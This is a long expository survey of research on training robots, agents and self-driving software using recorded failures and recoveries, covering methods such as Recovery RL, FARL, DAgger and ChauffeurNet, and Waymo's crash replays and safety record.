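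The last seconds before a crash are difficult to learn from, even with good examples. Bad drivers often brake hard just before hitting something, while good drivers rarely need to. Hard braking is therefore typical of bad runs, even though it is the right response and the real mistake came earlier. The intensive-care records have the same flaw, since doctors give more drugs to patients who are already dying.

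One way to assign blame for a failure is to give later steps more weight than earlier ones. Zhang, Wurzberger and colleagues (2025) do this in *Autonomous Learning from Success and Failure*, for agents that learn from their own attempts to reach a goal. If an agent sets out for point B and ends up at point C, the attempt is a good example of how to reach C and a bad example of how to reach B. The agent learns from both, but weights the bad example by γ^(T − t) at step t of a run with T steps. With γ = 0.99, the weight is 0.37 for a step 100 moves before the end and 0.05 for one 300 moves before the end. If the decisive mistake came that early, the rule would put most of the blame on the wrong steps.

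*Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (Islam, 2026) describes a more precise method called CHALIDE. It groups stretches of behaviour by strategy, looks for the point where a failed run departs from the successful strategies, and penalises the agent only for copying the run at that point. The sound steps before it can still be used as examples.

Islam tests a related method, CCHAL, which gives every decision a graded weight instead of singling out one point. The data are real records, not simulations, and come from a university tutoring program and three collections of hospital files in which failure means the patient went into septic shock.

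The weight has two parts. The first spreads the result of a whole run over its decisions, assuming that similar decisions in similar states deserve similar credit. The second measures how much decisions differ between successful and failed runs in similar states. For each state, the method finds the 15 most similar states in successful records and the 15 most similar in failed ones, then compares what people did next. Suppose doctors chose the first of two possible treatments in 12 of the 15 successful cases and 3 of the 15 failed ones. The difference is about 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1, before a final rescaling. If doctors chose it equally often in both groups, the difference is 0 and the method treats the decision as routine.

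CCHAL multiplies the two parts and uses the product to set how closely it copies each decision in the successful runs. It uses the failed runs again to learn a reward function, which has to rank successful runs above failed ones.

The table shows the Jaccard scores of different versions at predicting recorded decisions. A score of 1 means the predictions match the decisions exactly.

| Version | Mayo Clinic | Christiana Care | MIMIC-III | Tutoring |
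|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.794 | 0.605 | 0.890 | 0.633 |
| Same credit for every step of a run | 0.558 | 0.467 | 0.766 | 0.630 |
| No comparison of decisions | 0.545 | 0.468 | 0.769 | 0.633 |
| No failed runs when learning rewards | 0.540 | 0.468 | 0.776 | 0.623 |

Locating the important decisions helped in all three hospital datasets but hardly at all in tutoring. Islam attributes this to length, because each student made only 10 decisions, while the Mayo Clinic records average 65 steps. It is easier to tell where a short run went wrong. Other measures improved less. On the Mayo Clinic data, the area under the ROC curve was 0.670 for the full method and 0.655 when the reward step used no failed runs.

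Nobody treated a patient on the method's advice, so its ability to predict doctors' decisions doesn't show that it can prevent shock. Islam compares only patients with a similar risk at the start, which reduces confounding, but doctors in the two groups may still have acted differently because their patients differed in ways the records do not show. The method also counts a dangerous habit as routine if successful and failed runs share it, because their decisions then do not differ.

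### A learner whose expert always fails

An agent can also find the faulty steps itself by trying alternatives. In *Adaptive Expert Guidance for Efficient On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Affinita, Xu and colleagues, 2026), an agent learned to cross a simulated frozen lake with guidance from an expert that never reached the other side.

The lake is a grid of 36 by 36 cells, about a third of which are holes. Rows of holes with gaps at alternating ends force the agent along a winding route of 123 cells with 25 turns. The agent steers by accelerating, but the ice is slippery, so each push has a 0.3 probability of going off at a right angle. The agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and nothing otherwise. Falling into a hole ends the attempt.

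The expert is a program that computes the shortest path and tries to follow it. The general route is sound, but the program always fails because the path runs close to the corners of the holes and the program doesn't allow for slipping.

During training, the expert and the learner take turns acting for fixed blocks of steps. The learner imitates the expert during the expert's blocks and learns from reward during its own. A single number sets the expert's share of the blocks. It rises when the expert's blocks lead to better results than the learner's and falls when they do not, and a small penalty for using the expert lowers it further. Once the share reaches zero, the learner continues alone.

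| Method | Crossings that reached the goal |
|---|---|
| The expert | 0% |
| Learning from reward alone | 0% |
| Copying the expert, then learning from reward | 0% |
| Kickstarting, which rewards similarity to the expert | 3.7% |
| JSRL, in which the expert plays the start of each attempt | 27.6% |
| Taking turns with a learned share | 98.5% |

The agent that learned from reward alone never left the starting area, so it never found a reward. The one that first copied the expert followed the expert's route into a hole. Taking turns worked because the learner got far enough along the route to discover where it had to leave it. No one had to label the expert's steps as good or bad.

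On another task in the same study, a grid with lava to cross, the method did worse than a version that reduced the expert's share on a fixed schedule. Its final average return was 0.42, compared with 0.64 for the fixed schedule.

The learner on the lake also has to fail in simulation. Falling into a hole carries no penalty except the end of the attempt, so the learner discovers which departures from the route are safe by trying them. Training lasts 20 million steps and each attempt lasts at most 700, so the learner makes at least 28,000 attempts. On a real lake, the first fall would end the training. Even after training, the learner fails in 1.5% of its crossings, so over 46 crossings it would have about an even chance of failing at least once.

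## Robots trained on recorded failures and recoveries

The learner on the frozen lake could fall thousands of times because the lake was simulated, but a robot arm that learns by trial and error on a workbench breaks real objects. Before it starts, a person can deliberately steer it into a few failures and show it how to back out of risky situations. In *Failure-Aware RL*, Li, Lei and colleagues (2026) trained a robot arm on recordings of such demonstrations, then let it continue learning by itself. The arm had 73.1% fewer failures on average than one trained without the recordings.

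The FARL method targets failures that a person has to put right, such as a broken glass, spilled water or an object knocked out of reach. Some of these are irreversible, while others only require someone to pick up a ball.

### One policy for the task and another for escaping danger

FARL takes its basic design from *Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020). Exploring and being careful are conflicting aims for a robot, and most earlier methods trained one policy to balance them. Recovery RL instead uses a task policy trained only to maximise reward and a separate recovery policy trained only to reduce danger.

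A network called the safety critic decides which policy controls the robot. It estimates the discounted probability that an action will lead to a violation, such as hitting a wall:

Q_risk(s, a) = c + (1 − c) γ_risk E[Q_risk(s′, a′)]

Here c is 1 if state s is already a violation and 0 otherwise, and γ_risk is a discount factor for risk. If the task policy proposes an action whose estimated risk is above a threshold, the robot carries out the recovery policy's action instead. The blocker in the Atari experiments could only reject an action or replace it with a simple fixed one.

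The discount factor γ_risk and the risk threshold determine how early the recovery policy takes over. In one simulated navigation task, γ_risk was 0.8 and the threshold was 0.3. An accurate critic assigns a risk of 0.8ᵏ to an action k steps before an inevitable violation. This is about 0.33 at five steps and 0.26 at six, so the recovery policy takes over five steps ahead. In a maze task, γ_risk was 0.5 and the threshold was 0.15, so the recovery policy takes over only two steps ahead. A higher γ_risk triggers recovery earlier, but Thananjeyan and colleagues found that if γ_risk is too high, the critic barely distinguishes safe states from unsafe ones.

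The critic and the recovery policy need examples of violations before the robot starts to explore. For the navigation tasks, the researchers staged violations by placing the robot at random points and steering it into the nearest obstacle. In another simulated task, the robot had to lift one block without toppling the others. Only 363 of the 20,000 recorded steps for this task were violations, and the method still worked well with 1,000 recorded steps.

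The researchers also tested Recovery RL on a real surgical robot that had to reach a target without touching plastic obstacles. Recovery RL's ratio of successes to violations was three times that of the next best method.

When the recovery policy steps in, Thananjeyan and colleagues record the action the task policy proposed, together with what happened after the recovery action. The task policy can then learn that its risky proposals do not get it closer to the goal. When the researchers recorded the recovery action instead, the robot rarely completed its task.

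### How Failure-Aware RL looks ahead

FARL starts with a robot that can already do its task moderately well. It also replaces the safety critic with a world model, a network that predicts how the scene will change after each action. In simulation, Li and colleagues prepared three sets of recordings for each task.

| Recordings | Amount and origin | What they train |
|---|---|---|
| Task demonstrations | 20 runs of middling quality from a trained agent | Task policy and world model |
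| Recovery demonstrations | 120 runs in which a script backs away from a near-failure | Recovery policy |
| Failure demonstrations | 20,000 to 200,000 sequences from failed runs | World model |

The researchers produced the failures by adding random noise to the actions of the pre-trained task policy. The recorded failures therefore resemble those that the same policy is likely to cause when it explores.

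Both policies first copy their demonstrations and then improve through offline reinforcement learning. After that, the robot starts to act, and it repeats the same steps at every moment:

1. The task policy proposes an action.
2. The world model predicts what would happen over the next H steps if the task policy stayed in control.
3. The program adds up the predicted failures, with later ones counting for less: C = Σ γ_riskⁱ ĉₜ₊ᵢ, where ĉ is the predicted failure signal at each step.
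4. If C is above a threshold, the recovery policy acts. Otherwise the robot carries out the proposed action.
5. The task policy learns from the result.

The recovery policy and the world model stop learning once the robot starts to act. Li and colleagues froze the recovery policy because they had too little failure data to keep training it safely.

Unlike Recovery RL, FARL records the recovery action itself, so the task policy learns from a safer action than the one it proposed. Li and colleagues prove that these corrections help the task policy improve if the recovery policy is very likely to choose a safe action in every state, which is impossible in a dead end.

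### Fewer failures in simulation, but still thousands

The researchers built FailureBench, a set of four simulated tasks. In Bounded Push, the arm pushes a puck to a target and must keep it inside the workspace. In Bounded Soccer, the arm hits a ball into a goal without letting the ball roll out of bounds. In Fragile Push Wall, it moves a fragile object to a target behind a wall and fails if the object touches the wall. In Obstructed Push, the arm has to avoid a fragile vase.

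The main baseline was Uni-O4, which trains a policy offline and then online in the same way but does nothing to avoid failures. Over a million steps of online training per task, FARL had 43.6% fewer episodes with a failure on average, and 65.8% fewer in the best case.

Li and colleagues then replaced one part of FARL at a time. One variant used the safety critic from Recovery RL in place of the world model. Another had no recovery policy and used the world model to search through random action sequences for a safe one. The table shows the average number of episodes with a failure.

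| Task | FARL | With Recovery RL's critic | With planning instead of a recovery policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded Push | 951 | 1,251 | 1,112 |
| Bounded Soccer | 879 | 1,687 | 2,023 |
| Fragile Push Wall | 3,393 | 4,234 | 3,753 |
| Obstructed Push | 1,915 | 2,175 | 2,229 |

Both parts made the biggest difference in soccer, where the ball keeps rolling after the arm touches it. In Obstructed Push, FARL's count varied by about 700 between runs, so its lead there may be due to chance.

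Even with both parts, training on Fragile Push Wall would have broken more than 3,000 objects if they had been real. The recorded failures that trained the world model would have broken many more.

Three standard methods for constrained reinforcement learning earned low rewards when they started from the same pre-trained policy. In Bounded Push, the best of them averaged a return of 421, compared with 4,594 for FARL. Li and colleagues compared these methods only on reward, so the result does not show which had the fewest failures.

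### Fifty attempts on a real arm

For the tests on a real arm, a person made all the demonstrations by remote control. Each of the three types of demonstration took 10 to 20 minutes, so preparing for a task took at most an hour. The arm had to push a supposedly fragile object past a wall, push an object while a person moved a decorative flower around in its path, and kick a ball across uneven turf without sending it out of bounds. Li and colleagues gave FARL and Uni-O4 the same pre-trained policy and the same amount of random exploration, and trained each for 50 episodes per task.

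The 73.1% reduction in these tests is in the number of failing steps. A collision that lasts several steps counts several times, so the number of separate accidents may have fallen by more or less than 73.1%.

The researchers also report that the FARL arm performed 11.3% better on average than it had before the online training. By the same measure, Uni-O4 gained 15.0%, from lower starting scores. FARL finished ahead on two tasks and slightly behind on the third, but scores varied so much between attempts that these differences may not mean much. The FARL arm therefore seems to have given up little or no reward for its caution.

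### Collisions as warnings, not as behaviour to copy

FARL trains its world model on recorded failures and never trains the task policy to copy them. In *Learning from Demonstration with Failure Awareness for Safe Robot Navigation*, Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) applied a similar rule to robots that drive through cluttered rooms, and also tested what happens without it. They recorded 200,000 steps in a simulator, 90% from successful runs and 10% from runs that ended in a collision.

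Their learning method estimates the value Q(s, a) of each recorded action and the value V(s) of each state. The policy then copies the recorded actions with the weight:

exp(β [Q(s, a) − V(s)])

The weight is small for a bad action but never zero. With β = 1, an action worth 2 less than the value of its state still has a weight of 0.14. Including the collision runs in the data that the policy copies can therefore make a robot unsafe, because it learns, to some extent, to steer the way other robots did just before they crashed.

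Mixing can also make a robot too cautious if collisions make up too much of the data used to estimate values. Like the extra deaths in the hospital training data, the extra collisions make the risk look higher than it is, so the robot may avoid gaps it could get through safely.

Wang and colleagues therefore trained the policy to copy only successful runs and used the collisions only to estimate values. Collisions made up 1.5% of the data for each value update, or about 4 steps in 256. Including them lowered the estimated value of unsafe actions, so a successful run that passed close to an obstacle got less weight than one that kept its distance.

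The researchers tested four methods on 50 journeys in each of three simulated rooms. The last column shows results for the hardest room, which was not in the training data.

| Method | Reached the goal | Collided | Ran out of time | Collided in the hardest room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying successful runs | 82.2% | 13.1% | 4.7% | 30.7% |
| Offline learning, all data mixed | 80.8% | 14.8% | 4.4% | 32.4% |
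| Offline learning, successful runs only | 83.3% | 12.3% | 4.4% | 27.4% |
| Collisions used only for values | 85.3% | 10.9% | 3.8% | 25.3% |

Mixing the data gave the worst results in this test. It made the robot less safe but not noticeably more timid. The robot trained on mixed data ran out of time no more often than the one trained only on successful runs, whereas a timid robot probably would have.

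Keeping the two roles separate lowered the collision rate by only 1.4 percentage points compared with training on successful runs alone, which is no more than the variation between repeated tests. The robot still hit something on a quarter of its journeys in the hardest room. Wang and colleagues also tried the policies on a real wheeled robot and a four-legged one. Only the policy that used collisions to learn values completed the courses without crashing or getting stuck, but the researchers show individual runs and give no failure rates.

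### Learning about danger in a simulator

Failures in a simulator don't damage anything real. *SafeMimic* (Bahety, Balaji and colleagues, 2025) used simulated failures to protect a real household robot that learns a task from one video of a person doing it. The robot's arm and hand differ from a person's, so it has to try variations on what it saw, and some of these could damage the robot or its surroundings.

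The researchers trained six networks in simulation, one for each type of failure: arm collisions, base collisions, joints reaching their limits, excessive force, a lost grip and a dropped object. The training data came from random and slightly faulty movements in varied scenes, and the simulated robot did not have to complete any task. On the real robot, each network rates the danger of every candidate movement, and the highest of the six ratings becomes that movement's score. The robot carries out the movement with the lowest score. If every candidate is too dangerous, the robot reverses its last movement and tries another way.

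A person who watched the robot judged 0.6% of its actions to be unsafe, compared with 14.2% when it explored without the networks. It completed at least 40% of its attempts at each of seven tasks, such as putting food in an oven. Policies trained to do the tasks using the same simulated data did much worse, and 9.5 to 10.8% of their actions were unsafe. Apparently, a simulator that is not good enough to teach a robot a task can still teach it what to avoid.

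If the risk were the same for each action, a robot would still have about a 45% chance of taking at least one unsafe action in 100. Not every unsafe action does lasting damage, but the networks would need to be far more reliable to protect something irreplaceable. Bahety and colleagues also acknowledge that they had to list the types of failure in advance and that the simulated scenes must resemble the real ones.

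### Staged failures and a robot's own failures

Few of robots' accidental failures become training data. The survey *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (2026) reports that researchers often discard failed runs or label them only roughly. Researchers who want to train robots on failures therefore usually have to produce them on purpose.

There are now several cheaper ways to obtain recordings of failures and recoveries. In *EgoRecovery* (2026), people set up failed scenes by hand and film themselves correcting them, which yields over ten times as much recovery data per hour as steering a robot. When real failures are too costly or dangerous, *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) recommends using a generative model to alter recordings of successful runs. Developers of self-driving cars invent crash scenarios for similar reasons.

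Staged failures cover only what someone thought to stage. A robot that people have steered into every nearby wall may still tip over a carton of milk. For FARL's real robot arm, a person staged failures that the arm seemed likely to run into. The arm's failure count fell sharply, but the tests used the same kinds of failure that the person had demonstrated.

In *FailPoint-X*, Li, Yan and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by collecting 629 failures that a simulated robot had caused by itself. They restored the scene to around the moment each failure began and had a person take over from there. Marking those moments took 5.4 hours, and the takeovers took another 14 hours.

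A policy trained to copy the person's recoveries recovered from new failures 29.4 percentage points more often than one given the same amount of extra training on ordinary demonstrations. Adding the failed runs to the training brought no clear further gain. But the success rate of the policy that copied recoveries fell by 30 points on the ordinary task. This drop is a reason to keep recovery in a separate policy, as Thananjeyan and colleagues did.

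*SEVI* (Shithil and Liu, 2026) hands control of the robot to a recovery policy when the predicted risk is high or when the prediction rests on too little evidence. In two simulated tasks and a real one, plugging in a USB connector, this led to between 13.4% and 57.1% fewer unsafe events than recovery based on risk alone. It can also trigger recovery for hazards that nobody staged, as long as the network detects that they are unfamiliar. The recovery policy may still fail to handle them, and Shithil and Liu do not claim to prevent every violation.

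### When it is too late to recover

A recovery policy is useful only while some action can still prevent the failure. Thananjeyan and colleagues checked which policy was in control when violations occurred. The recovery policy had already taken over in at least 95% of violations in the simulated block-lifting task and more than 80% in the maze. In those cases the critic had detected the danger, but either it did so too late or the recovery policy chose poor actions. On the real surgical robot, the recovery policy was never in control during a violation, so the critic had failed to detect the danger.

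SafeMimic's method of reversing the last movement has the same limit, because reversing the arm's movement can't repair a plate the robot has dropped and broken. When the robot in *Recova* (2026) has no suitable recovery, a person resolves the failure, and that demonstration becomes training data.

The robot then has to know when to call for help. In *When to Ask for Help*, Xie, Tajwar and colleagues (2022) trained simulated agents to recognise states they cannot leave without outside help, such as when a mug has fallen out of reach. The researchers call them irreversible, but a person can put the mug back, so these states are not strictly irreversible failures.

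A person can find the step at which an agent became permanently stuck by checking only a few points in the recording. Because a stuck agent stays stuck, the person can start in the middle. If the agent could still have recovered from there, the mistake came later, and if not, it came earlier. Each answer halves the remaining stretch, so 17 answers are enough for 100,000 steps. In a maze task, about 3,260 answers covered all 200,000 states that the agent visited.

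A classifier learns from these labels, and the agent asks for help when the classifier judges that it is probably stuck. The agent also learns to avoid such states, because every action that leads into one gets the value:

(R_min − ε) / (1 − γ)

R_min is the lowest possible reward and ε is a small extra penalty, so the agent would get this value if it received slightly less than the worst reward forever. In two tasks with a simulated arm, agents asked for help 80 and 124 times, or roughly once every 25,000 steps. The best earlier methods needed up to 15 times as many interventions.

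These agents still had to get stuck repeatedly to learn, and all the tests were in simulation. Xie and colleagues warn that if an agent first gets stuck late in training, the classifier may misclassify the new state as safe, and the agent may go a long time without asking for help. Asking promptly helps only if a person can repair the damage, so an agent that might break a vase would have to ask before touching it.

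## Driving software that imitates careful drivers

A person can deliberately steer a robot arm into a few collisions, but nobody can stage crashes with strangers on a public road. Developers of self-driving cars do, however, have a huge supply of recordings of careful driving. By copying these recordings, a policy can learn without any crashes to keep its lane, stop at red lights and leave room for cyclists.

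Careful drivers rarely come near a crash, so their recordings show neither where the danger begins nor how to get out of it. If every recorded driver passes parked cars at a distance of a metre or more, a learner cannot tell whether 30 centimetres would be uncomfortable or disastrous, and it never sees what a good driver does at that distance. A pessimistic learner would avoid the smaller distance because it is missing from the data, but a learner that only copies has no such preference, and sooner or later a small error will bring it that close to a parked car.

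### How small errors grow

Plain copying trains a policy only on situations the expert got into. Once the policy is driving, its own actions determine its next inputs. If the car drifts slightly to the right, the policy receives a view of the road that no recording contains. It then has to extrapolate to choose its next action, and the car may drift further.

Ross and Bagnell worked out how bad this can get. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restated the result and proposed a remedy. Let ε be the learner's error rate, meaning how often it chooses a different action from the expert in the states the expert visits. Let each of T steps cost between 0 and 1. The learner's expected total cost then exceeds the expert's by at most T²ε. With an error rate of 0.001 and 100 steps, the bound is:

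100² × 0.001 = 10

The worst case shows where the square comes from. An average error rate of 0.001 over 100 steps adds up to 0.1. If all of that falls on the first step, the learner has a 10% chance of going wrong immediately. A learner that goes wrong and never recovers incurs the full penalty of 1 on each of the 100 steps, so the expected total is 10% of 100, or 10. If the errors are spread evenly over the drive, the expected total is about 5. Doubling the length of the drive doubles both the chance of an error and the number of steps penalized afterward, so the bound quadruples. Ross and Bagnell found an example in which the extra penalty grows this way.

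### Letting the learner drive while the expert corrects it

The remedy is called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. It works in rounds:

1. The expert drives, and the policy learns to copy the expert.
2. The policy drives, and the expert labels each state it reaches with the action the expert would have taken there.
3. The program adds these labels to all the earlier data, retrains the policy and goes back to step 2.

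The expert's labels now cover the learner's own mistakes, including the drift to the right, so the learner finds out how to correct them. The bound on extra cost falls to uTε, plus a constant that does not grow with T. Here ε is the error rate in the states that the learner itself visits. The number u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert drives from then on. With u = 1, the main term is:

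1 × 100 × 0.001 = 0.1

This hundredfold improvement depends on u being small, which requires the expert to be able to correct a mistake within a few steps. An expert can steer a drifting car back to the middle of its lane but cannot recover one that has gone off a bridge. If one wrong action can ruin the rest of the drive, u can be as large as T, and the bound is 10 again. Ross and colleagues make this point about an earlier method with the same bound. DAgger therefore corrects the small errors that lead towards an irreversible failure, but its guarantee is of little use when a single error can cause one.

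Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game and Super Mario Bros., where a fall does no harm. On a road, collecting the data is dangerous because the policy has to make mistakes before the expert can label them. Early policies make the most mistakes, and the number of training rounds in DAgger's guarantee grows almost in proportion to the length of the drive. A safety driver can take the wheel and demonstrate a recovery, but only from positions that are safe enough to let the car reach. DAgger has the policy act first, though the policy could instead query the expert before acting whenever a state looks unfamiliar.

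### ChauffeurNet and the half-metre shift

Researchers at Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, wanted data on recovering from driving errors without letting a bad policy drive on real roads. In *ChauffeurNet*, Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018) trained a network on about 60 days of continuous expert driving, divided into roughly 26 million examples. A separate perception system turned camera and laser data into a simple overhead map that showed other road users as boxes. The network used this map to predict the car's path over the next two seconds.

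A policy trained only by copying got stuck behind parked cars on narrow streets or hit them. It could also learn to rely on the car's own recent movements, which were included in the map. An expert who is already braking is usually about to stop, so the network may learn to stop at a stop sign only if the car is already slowing down. Such a network would not start braking on its own when driving. The researchers therefore hid the past movements in half of the examples.

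A map this simple is also easy to edit. The researchers took a recorded path and moved the car at the midpoint by up to half a metre in each direction, then turned it by up to 60 degrees. They fitted a smooth curve from the original start through the new point to the original end. Each edited example shows a car in the wrong place and how it can get back, without anyone having to drive the route. The researchers kept the new paths that ran into other cars or off the road, because their recordings contained no real collisions.

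The network was not supposed to copy the collisions, so the researchers added penalties to its training. The collision penalty measures how far the car's predicted position overlaps with other road users:

L = (1/WH) Σ B(x, y) · Obj(x, y)

W and H are the width and height of the map in pixels. B(x, y) is the predicted probability that the car will cover pixel (x, y), and Obj(x, y) is 1 if another road user is there and 0 if not. A second penalty does the same for everything off the road. If the network had trained only on the original recordings, it would soon have followed the careful drivers closely enough to predict no overlaps, and the collision penalty would have stopped having any effect. The edited paths keep producing overlaps for the penalty to act on.

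One part of the training rewarded the network for copying a path that another part penalised. The researchers gave edited examples a tenth of the normal weight. In the final version, they also switched off the imitation part for a random half of all examples.

Bansal and colleagues compared five versions in simulation. All five could follow a lane and stop at signs and red lights. They performed differently in harder situations, each of which had 20 variations.

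| Version | Hit a parked car | Returned to its lane after starting out of position |
|---|---|---|
| Copying only | About half the time | Never |
| With edited paths | About half the time | In the slower half of the runs |
| With edited paths and penalties | About half the time | In the slower half of the runs |
| The same, with imitation at half weight | About half the time | Always |
| The same, with imitation off for half the examples | 10% | Always |

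The edited paths taught the policy to recover, but adding the penalties made little difference in the parked-car test until training no longer required imitation in every example. The remaining 10% may include runs that could not have succeeded, since the car sometimes started too fast to get round the obstacle. Behind a slow car, the final version did worse than the version with half-weight imitation, twice trying to overtake and grazing the edge of the road.

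Choosing a policy by an ordinary accuracy test would have led to the wrong choice. On 10,000 recorded examples, the version that only copied the experts predicted their paths more accurately than the final version but drove far worse. Choosing by accuracy would also have led to the wrong choice among Ren and Liao's models of sepsis treatment.

The final version also drove a real car through turns and stop signs, although Bansal and colleagues did not consider it fully competitive with conventional planning software. Its caution depends on someone having specified what counts as harm. Defining harm as overlap with the roadside or with a box marking another object covers most crashes, but not driving into a flooded underpass.

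### Adding a reward for keeping clear

Edited paths cover only small departures from what an expert did. In *Imitation Is Not Enough*, Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022) let a policy make its own mistakes in a simulator and learn from the results. They started from more than 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco, cut into ten-second segments.

The reward for avoiding collisions is min(d − 1, 0), where d is the distance in metres to the nearest vehicle. It is 0 as long as the car stays at least a metre away, then falls steadily to −1 at contact. A similar term penalises the car for coming within a metre of the road's edge. The reward thus defines where the danger begins, which the recordings cannot show. It also penalises near misses, and it led to fewer failures than a flat penalty of −1 for each crash.

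The policy maximises a sum of two parts:

expected return + λ × average log-probability of the expert's actions

The second part keeps the driving natural where recordings are plentiful, and λ sets its weight. In situations that no recording covers, only the reward guides the policy.

Most driving is uneventful, so the researchers trained a classifier to find the difficult segments. It learned from about 86,000 human-labelled examples to predict whether Waymo's planning software would have a collision or near miss if it drove the segment again in simulation. All the methods worked best when trained on the hardest 10% of segments.

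The table shows how often each method crashed or left the road, and how far it drove compared with the expert. MGAIL is an imitation method that trains in the simulator and matches the expert's behaviour over a whole segment, not just action by action.

| Method | Failures, hardest 1% of segments | Failures, all segments | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain copying | 5.79% | 3.64% | 98% |
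| MGAIL | 4.21% | 2.45% | 97% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 4.33% | 5.60% | 71% |
| Copying plus reinforcement learning | 2.59% | 2.81% | 88% |

On the hardest segments, the combination had 38% fewer failures than MGAIL. Over all segments it had no advantage over MGAIL and covered less ground, so some of its safety may come from slower driving. With a small extra reward for progress, it went considerably further without losing much safety.

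When the researchers trained only on the hardest 1% of segments, plain copying got worse, failing on 7.66% of the hardest test segments, while the combination failed on 3.61%. A learner that has to infer what drivers care about needs to see a lot of ordinary driving, but an explicit penalty reduces that need.

These policies were still far from safe. A failure in 2.81% of ten-second segments is about one every six minutes. Some of these failures come from the simulator, in which other road users repeat their recorded movements and cannot brake for a car that behaves differently. Lu and colleagues examined 40 failures by the combined policy and found that 15 were collisions of this kind, compared with 6 of 40 for MGAIL. The simulator therefore exaggerates some dangers, but it also omits the surprising ways real drivers respond to a strange manoeuvre.

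### Seventy-two fatal crashes, replayed

Neither project used real crashes. Waymo has also directly used other drivers' irreversible failures, but to test its software. *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2021) started with all 107 fatal crashes from 2008 to 2017 in Chandler, Arizona, where Waymo runs driverless taxis. Excluding crashes with missing records, unsuitable vehicles or roads that the software could not use left 72.

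An outside engineering firm reconstructed the crashes from police reports, photographs, witness statements and other records. Its staff did not know that Waymo would use the results or why. The researchers then replaced one driver at a time with Waymo's software. The initiator is the road user who first did something unexpected, such as running a red light, and the responder is the one who had to react. In some crashes the software could take only one of these roles, so there were 91 simulations in all.

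If the human driver had been speeding, a simulated car that kept to the limit would reach the junction later and miss the crash. The researchers therefore usually timed the simulated car so that the two vehicles would collide if neither reacted. They started it far enough back that its sensors could not yet detect the other vehicle.

| Role taken by the software | Simulations | Crash avoided | Crash less severe | No change |
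|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initiator | 52 | 52 | 0 | 0 |
| Responder | 39 | 32 | 4 | 3 |

As initiator, the software never had to brake hard or swerve. It stopped at the red light, waited for a gap or stayed in its lane. As responder, it avoided 32 crashes, 20 of them without an emergency manoeuvre, often by slowing down early. All four crashes that it made less severe involved a vehicle turning left across its path. In one of them, the estimated risk of serious injury fell from 11% to 0.7%, and in another only from 48% to 37%. In the three unchanged crashes, another vehicle hit the car from behind. Waymo's *Replaying real life* (2021) publicly described the study as the first of its kind from a company in the field.

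The perfect score for initiators is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. Many of these crashes happened because a person ran a red light or drifted out of a lane, and software that reliably does neither will pass almost by design. The crashes involve only human mistakes, while software may fail in ways that people do not, as Scanlon and colleagues acknowledge. Even for crashes of the same kind, 52 successes are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 6% at 95% confidence.

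The responder results have a different weakness. They compare the software only with humans who had been in fatal crashes. Drivers who met the same hazard and braked in time do not appear in the police files, so the 82% success rate does not measure the software's advantage over a typical attentive driver.

The reconstructions are also uncertain. Each one gives a single version of events, mostly without the surrounding traffic that might have blocked the car's view. The roads were dry and the simulated sensors performed at their average level. Some of the crashes were only narrowly avoided. But the researchers made the test harder by not letting the other party react and by counting the worst of five runs of each simulation.

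Waymo also considers every collision it learns of for a larger set of several thousand test scenarios, and engineers can improve the software when it fails one. Scanlon and colleagues warn against relying on the 72 crashes alone, since developers could end up fitting the software to those particular cases.

### The record on real roads

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo reports 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, and 95% fewer with serious injuries or deaths, which is about 3 such crashes instead of the 58 expected at the human rate. As in the simulations, the reduction varied by type of crash. Injury crashes between vehicles at intersections were down 96%, but rear-end injury crashes were down only 48%.

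The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) has independently checked part of this record. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) explains that companies report scrapes too minor for private drivers to mention, while people leave about half of all crashes unreported. The researchers therefore counted only crashes that a person would normally report to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer of these crashes than human drivers, and 81% fewer crashes with injuries. The difference in reportable crashes ranged from 76% fewer in Phoenix to 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small.

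This is strong evidence about injuries but weaker evidence about deaths, which Waymo's comparison combines with serious injuries. Its total mileage is also just short of the 275 million miles without a death that the RAND calculation would require, and the software changed while those miles were being driven.

The record also cannot show how much imitation contributed, because it compares an entire service with human drivers, some of whom are drunk or half asleep. The service relies on laser sensors, detailed maps, checks for hardware faults and billions of miles of simulated driving, and it operates in areas the company has chosen.

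Waymo now also simulates hazards that its cars have never encountered. Waymo (2026) describes a model, built on Google DeepMind's Genie 3, that generates matching camera and laser data from a written description. Its examples include a tornado, a flooded street with floating furniture and a broken-down truck facing the wrong way. Engineers can also replay a real drive and change what the car did, which takes the idea behind ChauffeurNet's half-metre shifts much further. The announcement gives no figures for the effect on crashes, and, as with staged robot failures, someone has to think of a scene before it can be simulated.

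A much more ordinary hazard caused trouble in November 2026, when three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on a freeway near Burlingame, California (Technopolis News, *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide*, 2026). Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that another tried to get past police vehicles that were holding back traffic. Waymo says that no collisions or injuries resulted.

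On November 11, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's cars from the state's freeways, calling the incursions "an imminent hazard to public safety". A restriction and corrective steps after similar incidents in May had not solved the problem. Waymo then chose to suspend freeway rides everywhere, but rides on ordinary streets continued. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) lists five areas that had offered freeway rides.

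Careful drivers go around a closure, so their recordings would contain few examples of a car among the cones and workers, or of how to leave safely. That gap may have contributed, but a fault in perception or an outdated map could have caused the same behaviour. Waymo's 82% figure provides little evidence about this hazard because its human benchmark leaves out freeways. The replayed crashes also provide little evidence, since Scanlon and colleagues excluded roads with speed limits above 45 miles per hour.

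## A proof that an agent can stay safe by asking a mentor

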